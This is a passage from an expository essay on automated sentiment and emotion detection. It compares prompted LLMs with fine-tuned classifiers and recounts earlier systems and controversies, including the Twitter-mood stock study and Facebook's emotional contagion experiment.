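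The five-star result is probably due more to missing information than to poor comprehension. Whether a lukewarm review gets two stars or three depends on how the site's users tend to rate. T5 could learn those habits from hundreds of thousands of rated reviews, but the prompt did not describe them.

ChatGPT did poorly on sentences that imply an opinion, such as Pang and Lee's example of a complaint that a battery "only lasts 2 hours". Its accuracy was slightly below the 56.1% it would have reached by always choosing the most common label. Adding one example of each polarity to the prompt raised its accuracy to 65.1%, close to that of the fully trained T5.

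Krugmann and Hartmann tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple polarity, using more than 3,900 texts from 20 datasets. Gosai and colleagues report that these models matched and sometimes beat established fine-tuned ones. Tohidi and colleagues add that accuracy was higher on longer texts and lower when the labels included "neutral".

### Changing the wording and adding examples

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 write five more prompts for each task. ChatGPT's scores usually changed little between prompts on simple polarity but varied widely on finding aspects. In the published version, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2024) trace some failures to single words. When the prompt included "analyze", for example, ChatGPT might write a long explanation despite instructions not to.

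A further test paired each text with one of ten prompts chosen at random, about half of which included examples. ChatGPT's accuracy on sentiment classification fell from an average of 78% with the original prompts to 73%, while that of Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, fell from 77% to 63%. A ranking based on a single prompt can therefore be misleading.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) points out that a test should not be called zero-shot if labelled texts were used to choose the prompt. Trying several prompts and keeping the one that does best on those texts lets the labels influence the system, even though the model never receives them.

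When labelled texts were scarce, the LLMs had a large advantage. With one example of each label, ChatGPT classified 95% of the Stanford sentences correctly and T5 only 59%. On average across the datasets, T5 needed five to ten times as many examples to match ChatGPT's performance with ten per label.

More examples in the prompt did not always help. ChatGPT's F1 for detecting whether a tweet supported or opposed something rose from 0.50 with no examples to 0.59 with one example per label, then fell to 0.43 with ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may have misled the model.

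A small model can also learn from an LLM's labels. In 2023 Xiang Deng and colleagues had an LLM label Reddit posts about the stock market, then trained a small model on those labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the small model did about as well as existing models trained on human labels. This method avoids most of the labelling by people and produces a model that needs little computing power to run.

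### Aspects and irony

ChatGPT could judge the polarity of an aspect that researchers had already marked, but it was much worse at finding the aspects itself. The most detailed task was to give the category, aspect, opinion words and polarity of every opinion in a restaurant review. On the 2015 reviews, ChatGPT's F1 was 0.10, compared with 0.41 for T5.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which requires an exact match. If the annotators marked "onion soup" and a model answers "soup", the whole answer counts as wrong. T5 had learned the annotators' habits from the training set, but ChatGPT had not.

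Zhang and colleagues therefore had three people check 150 of the LLM answers by hand. On the task of finding aspects and their polarity, annotators accepted 58% of the answers after studying the official rules and 68% when they had only the prompt. For the most detailed task, the figures were 27% and 40%. Exact matching had understated the model's ability, but the model still made many real errors.

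Adding one example of each polarity to the prompt raised ChatGPT's F1 for identifying aspects and their polarity in restaurant reviews from 0.54 to 0.64, but T5 reached 0.75 when trained on the full training set.

Adding five examples of each label to the prompt raised ChatGPT's F1 on irony detection from 0.69 to 0.84, compared with 0.79 for T5. The best system in the 2018 competition that supplied the tweets had reached 0.71. With ten examples of each label, ChatGPT's score fell to 0.80, so the size of the gain depended partly on which examples the prompt contained. Without examples, an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, scored higher than ChatGPT, at 0.77. Zhang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT's training on human preferences had made it too sensitive to some kinds of negative language.

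### Neutral reviews in Turkish

Karakaş and Şimşek compared LLMs with BERTurk, a Turkish version of BERT that they fine-tuned on about 5,100 positive, negative or neutral product reviews.

| Model | Accuracy, three labels | Share of neutral reviews recognised | Accuracy without neutral reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, fine-tuned | 83.7% | 61% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 77.3% | 31% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% | 16% | 86.8% |

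On all three labels, BERTurk beat every LLM. Logistic regression on weighted word counts, a method that long predates pretrained models, reached 79.6% and also beat every LLM except GPT-OSS, which was about as accurate as the regression on the reviews it labelled.

Most of the errors were on neutral reviews, 70% of which Llama labelled positive. In a typical one, the reviewer advises customers to order a larger size because the item is narrow, and calls the quality average. A reader could reasonably call this mixed, mildly negative or neutral. BERTurk had been trained on thousands of examples of how the annotators labelled such cases.

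In the last column, BERTurk looks only as good as Qwen at telling positive from negative because reviews that it labelled neutral count as errors. These were nearly all of its errors there, and when it chose positive or negative, it was right 99.3% of the time.

Two features of the test probably favoured BERTurk. The LLMs were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and much stronger models existed. The researchers had also removed punctuation, numbers and common function words from the reviews, apparently for all the models. BERTurk had adapted to such text during fine-tuning, while the LLMs had to interpret it without preparation.

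### German plays, newspapers and tweets

Klähn and colleagues wanted to know which method a historian or literary scholar could use without training a model. They tested dictionaries, ready-made fine-tuned models and LLMs on eleven German datasets. Seven contained recent reviews and social media posts. The other four consisted of:

- 772 sentences from a Berlin stock exchange newspaper of 1872 to 1930
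- 200 speeches from the plays of Gotthold Ephraim Lessing
- 1,010 sentences of literary criticism from historical newspapers
- 270 sentences from novels

Dictionaries were no longer competitive. The fine-tuned models, trained on modern tweets and reviews, did not transfer well to historical texts. Llama 3.1 70B did best overall, averaging about 97% of the highest published score for each dataset. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and several models with about 8 billion parameters scored only slightly lower.

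A much smaller kind of model, trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, also did well on the historical texts. The researchers used it to test whether statements such as "The sentiment is negative" followed from each text. The version based on BERT averaged about 84% of the best published scores and could run on a modern laptop.

Results varied widely around the average of 97%. On posts about the German railway company, Llama 3.1 70B reached 63.7%, while a model fine-tuned on that dataset had reached 85.1%. A fine-tuned model also scored higher on the stock exchange newspaper. The best published scores for the plays, novels and literary criticism were much easier to match because they dated from 2017 to 2019, before researchers had applied models like BERT to these texts.

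### Health forums and student surveys

LLMs had a much larger lead in a study of patients' posts. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (Li, Karampatakis and colleagues, 2025) used 200 posts from each of two British online communities for people with asthma and other lung conditions. Five experts labelled every post, and the majority's choice counted as correct. The LLMs, which included GPT-4.1, o3, DeepSeek and Llama 3.1, were right 81% to 89% of the time. Versions of BioBERT, a BERT model for medical text, and dictionaries such as VADER were right 48% to 72% of the time.

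The LLMs scored well, but the comparison was uneven. Their prompts contained the experts' own rules for difficult cases, such as posts with mixed feelings. BioBERT was trained on tweets about Covid-19 and other subjects, many of which a program had labelled. The experts had labelled 400 other forum posts while writing their rules, so the researchers could have tried fine-tuning BioBERT on those.

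The earlier systems were also barely better than guessing. The published recall figures imply that 105 of 200 posts were positive in one community and 137 of 200 in the other, so always answering "positive" would have been right 52.5% and 68.5% of the time.

Li and colleagues also had some models report how confident they were. When o3 was given examples in the prompt, its higher-confidence answers were more accurate, so a clinic could send posts with low-confidence answers to a person. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini almost always reported high confidence, so their ratings were useless for this purpose.

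Agreement between models can be weak evidence of accuracy. In *So Many Opinions, So Many LLMs*, Akinde, Akinde and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs and four older classifiers assign one of six emotions to each answer in student surveys. They conclude that the LLMs were more accurate, but they could not measure accuracy because nobody had labelled the answers. They did find that the LLMs produced similar totals. Each of the four assigned anger to 46 of the 293 answers from 2021, while the classifiers' totals ranged from 18 to 54.

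Equal totals do not prove that the models chose the same 46 answers, or that those students were angry. LLMs trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. The prompt offered no neutral option, so the models had to assign an emotion even to a plain request for more parking. The 2019 figures are also unreliable because each model's counts add up to between 242 and 262, although the paper reports 142 answers.

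### Tests of newer models

Published comparisons often use models that are one or two years old. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, from November 2026, says it is still debated whether prompted LLMs can replace fine-tuned models. For emotions, it cites a study by Bucher and Martini in which small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4 and Claude on every task. In another study, by Meinert and Koufakou, a Llama model prompted without examples scored below a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and adding examples closed the gap on only some datasets.

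Competition results also leave it unclear whether prompted LLMs outperform earlier systems, because many teams combine the two approaches. SemEval-2025 Task 11 covered emotion detection in more than 30 languages, many of which have little labelled text. Some of its strongest teams fine-tuned LLMs on the competition's training data or combined the answers of several models.

*NEPSEE* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5, two Gemini models and two open Qwen models labeled Nepali sentences in October 2026. The prompt repeated the instructions given to the human annotators. With three labels, Claude had the highest macro F1, 0.019 above NepBERTa, a fine-tuned Nepali model that scored 0.877. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.015 to 0.051, so the test does not show which of the two is better. A classifier that used weighted word counts scored 0.766.

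Claude matched a specialised model without training on the labelled sentences, in a language with far less text online than English. But it received 40 to 60 sentences at a time, while the other LLMs received one. Seeing neighbouring sentences may have helped it apply the labels consistently.

More powerful models seem to add little to some tasks. *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI* (2026) found little benefit from using Claude Opus 4.5 instead of open LLMs on sentences from financial news. All the models' scores tended to be higher when a company's earnings beat expectations, but no model's scores were significantly related to the next day's share returns.

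Ordinary prompts also discard information about uncertainty. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, from April 2026, compares GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with a RoBERTa fine-tuned on the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. RoBERTa produces a probability for each of the 28 labels in a single run. To estimate comparable probabilities from an LLM's answers, researchers must run the prompt several times and count how often each label appears.

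### Why GPT-4o and film-review annotators disagree

A score does not show whether the model or the annotators made the mistake. Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, had GPT-4o label about 150,000 phrases and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They then compared its labels with the averaged ratings of the original annotators:

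| | GPT-4o: negative | GPT-4o: neutral | GPT-4o: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: negative** | 35,349 | 7,203 | 230 |
| **People: neutral** | 14,408 | 39,082 | 3,990 |
| **People: positive** | 2,505 | 15,601 | 31,661 |

The two agreed on 71% of the texts, a kappa of about 0.56. In 94% of the disagreements, one of them had chosen "neutral". They gave opposite labels, one positive and one negative, to only 2,735 texts, fewer than 2%.

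The researchers studied 457 of these reversals. In some, GPT-4o interpreted the words too literally. For example, it labelled both "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" and "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" as positive. Sarcasm accounted for only 30 cases, fewer than the 72 that combined contradictory words, such as "worthy and devastating".

In other cases, GPT-4o seems to have judged the film's subject rather than the reviewer's opinion of the film. It labelled "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" as negative, although this is praise for a film about an unpleasant subject. The prompt did not mention films and told the model to ignore any context outside the text. Telling it to judge the reviewer's opinion of the film might have prevented such errors.

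Some of the texts were also fragments, because the dataset includes every phrase a parser found. One was "Going to win any academy awards", which people had rated as strongly positive and GPT-4o as negative. Messerschmidt and colleagues suggest that the model wrongly assumed a familiar phrase. But "any" normally follows a negative, so GPT-4o may have correctly guessed that the full sentence contained "not".

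Two of the researchers judged all 457 texts themselves and agreed with GPT-4o's label in 44% of cases. They agreed with 71% of its "positive" labels but only 18% of its "negative" ones. How the researchers selected the texts may explain much of this difference. They kept only texts that people had rated as strongly positive where GPT-4o's label was "negative", but kept every case where its label was "positive", including many that people had rated as only slightly negative.

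### Old test sets and noisy labels

Many of the test sets have been online for years. If an LLM's training data included a review and its rating, the model may have partly memorized the answer. Messerschmidt and colleagues think GPT-4o was probably trained on the Stanford labels. Its answers differed from 29% of those labels, so it was not simply reproducing them, but it might score lower on new sentences.

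Flan-UL2 scored 97.4% on IMDb in Zhang and colleagues' test, higher than both ChatGPT and the fine-tuned T5. However, this result was not really zero-shot, because the collection of tasks Google used to train the Flan models includes IMDb. On three-label tweets, Flan-UL2 scored only 47.4%.

Fine-tuned models can also have been trained on test data. Klähn and colleagues note that the training data of the ready-made German models they used overlapped with the tweets and reviews in the test. New labels, like those for the Nepali sentences and the health forums, reduce the problem, although an LLM's training data may still include the texts themselves.

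Errors in the labels also limit the scores that systems can reach. Before choosing their Persian datasets, Tohidi and colleagues had a native speaker check 150 texts from each of five public collections. In one collection, the speaker judged 136 of the 150 labels (91%) correct.

Random labelling errors lower every system's score, but systematic ones favour fine-tuned models. If annotators routinely label complaints about late deliveries as neutral, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same. A prompted LLM that labels these complaints negative will lose points, even though many readers would prefer its labels. Part of a fine-tuned model's lead may therefore come from predicting how one group of annotators labels text. This is useful to a company that wants its own labelling rules followed, but it is not evidence that the model understands the text better.

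### Emotional intelligence tests

Tests of emotional intelligence describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels, or what that person or a friend should do about it. In an invented example, a man jokes about failing his driving test for the third time, and the question is whether his friend should laugh along, recommend another instructor, ask how he is taking it, or change the subject. A sentiment classifier could label the joke as positive, but that label would not help in choosing an answer.

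In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five emotional intelligence tests to six LLMs, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models chose the correct answer 81% of the time on average, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for all five tests, and people found these about as difficult as the originals.

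The tests existed before the models, so some questions may have been in the training data. The correct answers come from experts or psychological theory, and LLMs were trained on a great deal of advice based on both. But the task is much closer to Elliott's simulation of taxi drivers than to counting emotion words, and the LLMs worked from ordinary descriptions that nobody had translated into goals and principles. Choosing the best of four supplied reactions is still easier than comforting someone in a conversation.

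## Where the technology was already in use, and why it later looked new

Companies and researchers had been using sentiment and emotion detection for years when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They used it to sort mail, track product reputations, coach call-centre staff and search for people at risk of suicide. The programs usually produced a score, a chart or a place in a queue, so the people whose words they analysed rarely saw the result.

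### Hostile mail and talk about films

*Smokey* (Spertus, 1997) presented a program for recognising abusive messages, which internet users called flames. The messages came from feedback forms on three political websites, including NewtWatch, which criticised the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, and the conservative Right Side of the Web. A search for obscenities would have worked badly, because only 12% of the flames contained any and more than a third of the vulgar messages were not flames. A crude insult to Gingrich was a flame at the Right Side of the Web but a friendly message at NewtWatch, so Spertus gave the program a list of "villains" for each site.

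Smokey works out the grammar of each sentence and checks it for 47 features, including short commands ("Get over it!"), "you" followed by a noun ("you bozos"), and signs of politeness or praise. It then uses these features to classify the message, following rules that another program learned from 720 labelled messages. On 460 other messages, Smokey caught 18 of the 28 flames and wrongly flagged 10 of the 432 acceptable messages, so more than a third of its warnings were false.

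Smokey was a prototype. Spertus suggested that the owner of a controversial website could use it to move mail that was probably friendly to the top of the inbox, since its mistakes there would do little harm. In *Smokey*, a short *Wired* article, Garfinkel called it an "AI-based system".

By 2001 Richard Tong had built a system that tracked online discussions of films and plotted the number of favourable and unfavourable messages over time. Turney and Littman report that it searched for phrases from a hand-built list, so each new subject would have needed a new list. They thought advertisers could use such timelines to track their campaigns, politicians to track public opinion, and traders to track opinions about shares.

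### Scores for companies and the public

In 2003 Turney and Littman noted that commercial programs for analyzing survey answers could group them but did not yet measure their polarity. Companies soon began to sell polarity measurement. Lexalytics, founded in January 2003, leased a text-scoring engine to other firms, which used it to filter documents, manage reputations and track sentiment about shares. Firms that monitored social media often built the engine into their own products, so their customers could depend on it without knowing its name.

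In 2004, Nigam and Hurst, of the company Intelliseek, described a similar system for analysing consumers' online messages. One part found sentences about a chosen topic, and another found favourable or unfavourable language. If a sentence matched both, the program treated the opinion as being about the topic. Nigam and Hurst then discussed how to combine many writers' opinions into one overall measure.

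Other scores were public. Peter Dodds and Chris Danforth of the University of Vermont have applied their Hedonometer, in use since 2008, to song lyrics, blogs, presidents' speeches and tweets. It scores a text from the happiness ratings of its words, and by 2020 it was collecting about 50 million tweets a day. Its website publishes a daily index, which Dodds and Danforth hoped governments would consult alongside other measures of well-being. The name goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 imagined an instrument that continuously recorded one person's pleasure. The modern version instead measures the words of many people.

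Call centres used software that analysed voices. Cogito, a Boston company founded in 2007, sold a program that measured features such as pace, pitch and interruptions during a call. It displayed prompts to the agent, for example to slow down or show more empathy. The insurer MetLife was using it by 2019. Callers heard only the agent, who might have become kinder because of a prompt.

### Facebook's search for suicidal posts

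In March 2017 Facebook began testing software in the United States that looked for posts likely to contain thoughts of suicide. According to Facebook's *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (2017), staff would review these posts even if no other user had reported them. Facebook's *Under the hood* explains how a later version worked:

1. One classifier scores the text of a post and another scores the comments below it. Each compares the words with those in earlier posts that people had identified as suicidal.
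2. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, takes these two scores and adds details such as the time of day, the day of the week and whether the post is on the writer's own page or a friend's.
3. Posts with high scores go to human reviewers, who can send the writer information about where to get help or contact the emergency services.

Scoring the comments separately let the program use the judgement of people who knew the writer. A post that is ambiguous to a stranger may get worried replies from friends. Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017) describes a tool that showed reviewers the points in a video where viewers' comments, reactions and reports increased. The company also used AI to choose which user-reported posts and videos its reviewers should look at first.

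Dan Muriello, a member of the team, said "we're not trying to make a mental health diagnosis" (Facebook, 2018). A high score could still lead to a visit from the police. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the health law scholar Mason Marks warned that fear of such visits might stop people from talking openly about suicide, and called for more transparency and evidence. Antigone Davis of Facebook replied that publishing too many details could allow people to "play games with the system".

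### Twitter mood and the stock market

*Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010) made the best-known claim for measuring a crowd's mood. It reported that tweets could help predict, with 87.6% accuracy, whether the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies' shares, would rise or fall each day.

"Twitter mood predicts the stock market" used a collection of 9.85 million tweets from 2008. The analysis included only tweets that had phrases such as "I feel" or "makes me" and no web links. A list of positive and negative words gave one score for each day. A program built for the study gave six more, for how calm, alert, sure, vital, kind and happy the tweets were. The program used 964 terms, made up of 72 from a psychological questionnaire and others that often occurred with them on web pages.

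They then used a method called Granger causality analysis, which tests whether one series of numbers helps to forecast another:

D*ₜ* = α + β₁D*ₜ*₋₁ + … + β*ₙ*D*ₜ*₋*ₙ* + γ₁X*ₜ*₋₁ + … + γ*ₙ*X*ₜ*₋*ₙ* + error

Here *D*ₜ is the change in the index on day *t*, and *X* is a mood score. If earlier moods add no information about *D*ₜ beyond that in earlier changes in the index, all the γ weights should be zero. Despite its name, the method does not show that one thing causes another.

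Only the calm score gave statistically significant results (p < 0.05), and only when *n* was between two and five days. Bollen and colleagues tested seven scores with seven values of *n*, so two or three of the 49 tests would be expected to reach significance by chance. The four significant results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they use overlapping data and one chance pattern could produce them all.

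The accuracy figure comes from a second experiment, in which a neural network predicted the index on 15 trading days in December 2008.

| Input, in addition to the index on the previous three days | Days predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 11 | 73.3% |
| positive and negative words | 11 | 73.3% |
| calm | 13 | 86.7% |
| calm and happy | 12 | 80.0% |
| calm and kind | 11 | 73.3% |
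| calm and alert | 9 | 60.0% |
| calm and vital | 9 | 60.0% |
| calm and sure | 7 | 46.7% |

Thirteen days out of 15 is 86.7%, so the famous 87.6% seems to have two digits swapped. The network was already right on 11 days without any tweets, so the calm score improved the forecast by only two days. Bollen and colleagues calculated that 13 correct guesses would be very unlikely with a coin toss, but a method that is right 73.3% of the time, as the network was without tweets, would get 13 or more days right in about 19% of such tests.

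Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce the result for the same period. They bought tweets from Twitter that contained the same phrases and built their own measures of calm, because the original program was not public and Bollen and colleagues had not given them meaningful help. With a simple word count, one of five tests was significant at the 0.05 level. When they extended the period back to July 2007, none was. They also criticised a formula that compared each day's mood with mood on the days before and after it, since a trader could not have known the later values. Bollen and colleagues had not used this formula for the neural network, but did not say whether they had used it for the Granger analysis.

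Lachanski and Pav could not rebuild the original calm score exactly, so they did not prove the published numbers wrong. They also believed from the start that markets are hard to beat. Still, their results suggest the effect depended on one program and one choice of dates.

A hedge fund, Derwent Capital Markets, tested the idea with real money and hired Bollen and Mao as consultants. It closed in less than a year and sold its assets for about £120,000. The fund should have done extremely well if the reported accuracy had lasted, although funds fail for many reasons. Pav estimated that this accuracy would have given a Sharpe ratio above 8. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies.

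Later findings are mixed. *Linking microblogging sentiments to stock price movement* (2023) lists a 2012 study that found a significant correlation between Twitter sentiment and share prices, and a 2015 study of 30 companies that found a weak one. Researchers who analysed roughly 100 million German tweets from 2011 to 2013 found no significant relationship between overall mood and the market. They did find one after accounting for users' follower counts, but running another analysis after a negative result gives more opportunity for a chance finding. More recent work on posts about particular companies reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, which is much more plausible than 8 and easier to explain, since such posts may contain information about the companies.

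### The Facebook emotional contagion experiment

Facebook used LIWC, the word-counting program, for an experiment on its own users. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported what happened when the company showed 689,003 people fewer of their friends' emotional posts for a week in January 2012. According to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019), one purpose was to test a claim that friends' happy posts made people unhappy.

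A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from LIWC's positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. By this measure, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out whenever the user loaded the news feed. In another, the same was true of negative posts. Two comparison groups lost a similar number of posts at random.

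The researchers then counted the emotional words in what people wrote themselves. The table gives the difference from the comparison groups in percentage points.

| Posts hidden | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change was about one word in a thousand, and Kramer described the result the same way in a statement reported by Pew Research Center. The standardised effect sizes were between 0.001 and 0.02, while researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. The differences were statistically significant because the sample was very large. Kramer and colleagues argued that the changes still mattered, since the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

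The interpretation is less secure than the counts. Kramer and colleagues concluded that friends' emotions influence people's own moods, and that copying could not fully explain the results, because hiding negative posts led people to write more positive words. Galen Panger, a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out that hiding one kind of post increases the share of the other. Suppose a feed has 100 posts, of which 46.8 are positive and 22.4 negative. Hiding half of the positive posts leaves 76.6 posts, and the share of negative ones rises from 22% to 29%. People may therefore have been copying the tone of a more negative feed. (The calculation ignores posts with both kinds of word.)

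LIWC also counted "happy" in "I am not very happy today" as positive. Random errors of this kind might even out over millions of posts, but only if word counts follow people's feelings. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window …?*, tested this by asking young adults several times a day how they felt. In four studies, the emotion words in their Facebook posts neither predicted their answers nor were predicted by them. Simulations with many more observations did produce significant relationships, but in three of six models these went in the wrong direction. Human readers' ratings of how emotional the posts were did predict the writers' feelings, so the posts contained information about feelings that the word count missed.

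Most of the public criticism was about consent. Bit by Bit's *6.2.1 Emotional Contagion* notes that the participants had not agreed to take part and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical oversight. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, had decided that its rules for research on people did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, written by the journal's editor, Inder Verma, in July 2014, said that Facebook had no obligation to follow those rules, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

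### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, Microsoft announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring emotions. New customers lost the feature at once, and existing customers could use it until the end of June 2023. Microsoft cited privacy and acknowledged that experts disagreed on how to define emotion and that the link between expressions and feelings did not hold across regions, groups of people and uses. Barrett and colleagues had made much the same objections in 2019, when they criticised the company's earlier Emotion API. Microsoft kept some face analysis available for Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

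So when LLMs became popular, one of the largest suppliers was already withdrawing an emotion detector that it had sold for years.

### Claims of a new ability

Some companies nevertheless presented emotion detection as new. In March 2024 Hume AI, founded by Alan Cowen after his research on facial expressions, advertised its voice interface as the first conversational AI with emotional intelligence. Two months later OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, which commented on a presenter's heavy breathing and described the emotions on another presenter's face. OpenAI said that its previous voice system had lost the speaker's tone because it converted speech to text before passing it to the language model.

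OpenAI's claim was accurate as a comparison with its own earlier product. Programs had been classifying tone of voice since the 1990s, but they did not hold a general conversation. Hume's claim is harder to defend. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, estimated users' emotional states and adapted its replies to them. Its developers reported more than 660 million users. Whether Hume was first depends on how much ability "emotional intelligence" requires, and there is no agreed threshold.

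These examples show how two companies described their products, not how many people believed the ability was new. Even before LLMs, developers underrated earlier systems, as Liu and colleagues did with the Affective Reasoner in 2003.

### Why it looked new

The technology may have looked new later partly because earlier systems worked out of sight. Lexalytics' engine ran inside other companies' products, callers never encountered the software used in call centres, and the Facebook experiment stayed out of sight until 2014. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the work was famous. CNN, *Time* and many other news outlets covered the Twitter study, the Hedonometer had a public website, and the Facebook experiment caused an international controversy.

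The form of the output probably mattered more. Someone who reads in the news that a computer has measured the mood of millions of tweets cannot easily check the claim or see how the program classified any one message. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day can immediately judge whether the reply fits. The reply also resembles what a sympathetic person would say, unlike a mood score, though both programs may identify the emotion in a message equally well.

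A reply can also make a program's emotion detection seem better than it was. "I'm sorry, that sounds hard" suits almost any complaint, so a program could give that answer after detecting only that a message was negative. Turney and Littman similarly proposed in 2003 that a chatbot could use polarity to decide whether a positive or negative response was more appropriate. They also thought that characters in computer games would seem more realistic if they reacted to the polarity of a player's words. But a program that could write a suitable reply to almost anything did not yet exist. PARRY, for example, had relied mostly on prepared sentences.

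XiaoIce complicates this explanation because it replied to hundreds of millions of people years before ChatGPT. But most of them were in Asia, so its success may have done little to change what people elsewhere expected of computers.

Researchers also worked in separate communities, which called their work content analysis, opinion mining or affective computing. This separation weakened some of the contested studies. Lachanski and Pav complain that Bollen and colleagues ignored what finance researchers knew about investors' moods, including that their effects usually appear at once and fade within a day or so. The Facebook study relied on a word list from psychology, although specialists in language processing had much better classifiers by then. Researchers in one field could easily have missed results in another, which may explain why experts sometimes overlooked earlier work. It doesn't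 explain why the technology looked new to the public, since most people read none of these fields' journals.

### Continuity and a break

Before LLMs, companies already paid for programs that judged reviews, complaints and conversations, and many now use LLMs for the same purposes. Some difficulties also remain, including sarcasm. Spertus cites a sarcastic message that thanked NewtWatch "for recognizing the power of Newt" and told it to keep up the good work. In 2026 Messerschmidt and colleagues found that GPT-4o still took some sarcastic film reviews literally. The methods are related too. OpenAI's 2017 network learned to represent polarity by predicting the text of reviews, and LLMs learn by predicting text on a much larger scale.

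The strongest evidence that LLMs were a break from earlier technology is how little people now have to prepare. To build Smokey, Spertus had to collect messages, have people label them, write rules for 47 features and list each website's villains. She would have needed to revise much of this to adapt Smokey to a football forum. The forum's owner can now tell an LLM in one sentence which team the members support, then ask it to flag abuse, explain its decision and draft a polite reply. No program before LLMs could do all of this across subjects.

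Computers could already detect emotion before 2022, so the task itself was not new. But LLMs are more than larger versions of Smokey, because Spertus had to do much of the work for Smokey herself.

### From labels to understanding and feeling

People sometimes infer that a system that identifies emotions must also understand or have them. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, partly because it had described feelings of its own in conversation. Google rejected the claim.

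Labelling emotions correctly is not enough to show that a system understands them. VADER outscored individual human raters at labelling the sentiment of tweets, but it only looks up word ratings and applies a few rules.

LLMs and VADER can get the same results on a test without working the same way. Changing one important fact in a message can reveal the difference. VADER would give the same score to a message about a safe dose of a painkiller as to one about a life-threatening dose, because it has no ratings for numbers. In the test by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 registered that change internally, so it had evidently connected the dose with the danger.

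Understanding an emotion is a matter of degree if it means connecting the emotion with its causes and likely consequences. Elliott's simulated taxi drivers could make these connections in a small world that Elliott had described in advance, and LLMs can make them for a far wider range of situations. But if understanding fear requires having felt it, tests of labels and connections cannot show whether a machine understands it.

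Detecting an emotion is different from having one. A nurse can recognise a patient's panic while remaining calm, and a toddler can be terrified without being able to name the feeling. How well a system detects emotions therefore doesn't establish whether it has any. LaMDA's descriptions of its feelings were also weak evidence that it had them, because it had learned from text in which people describe theirs.
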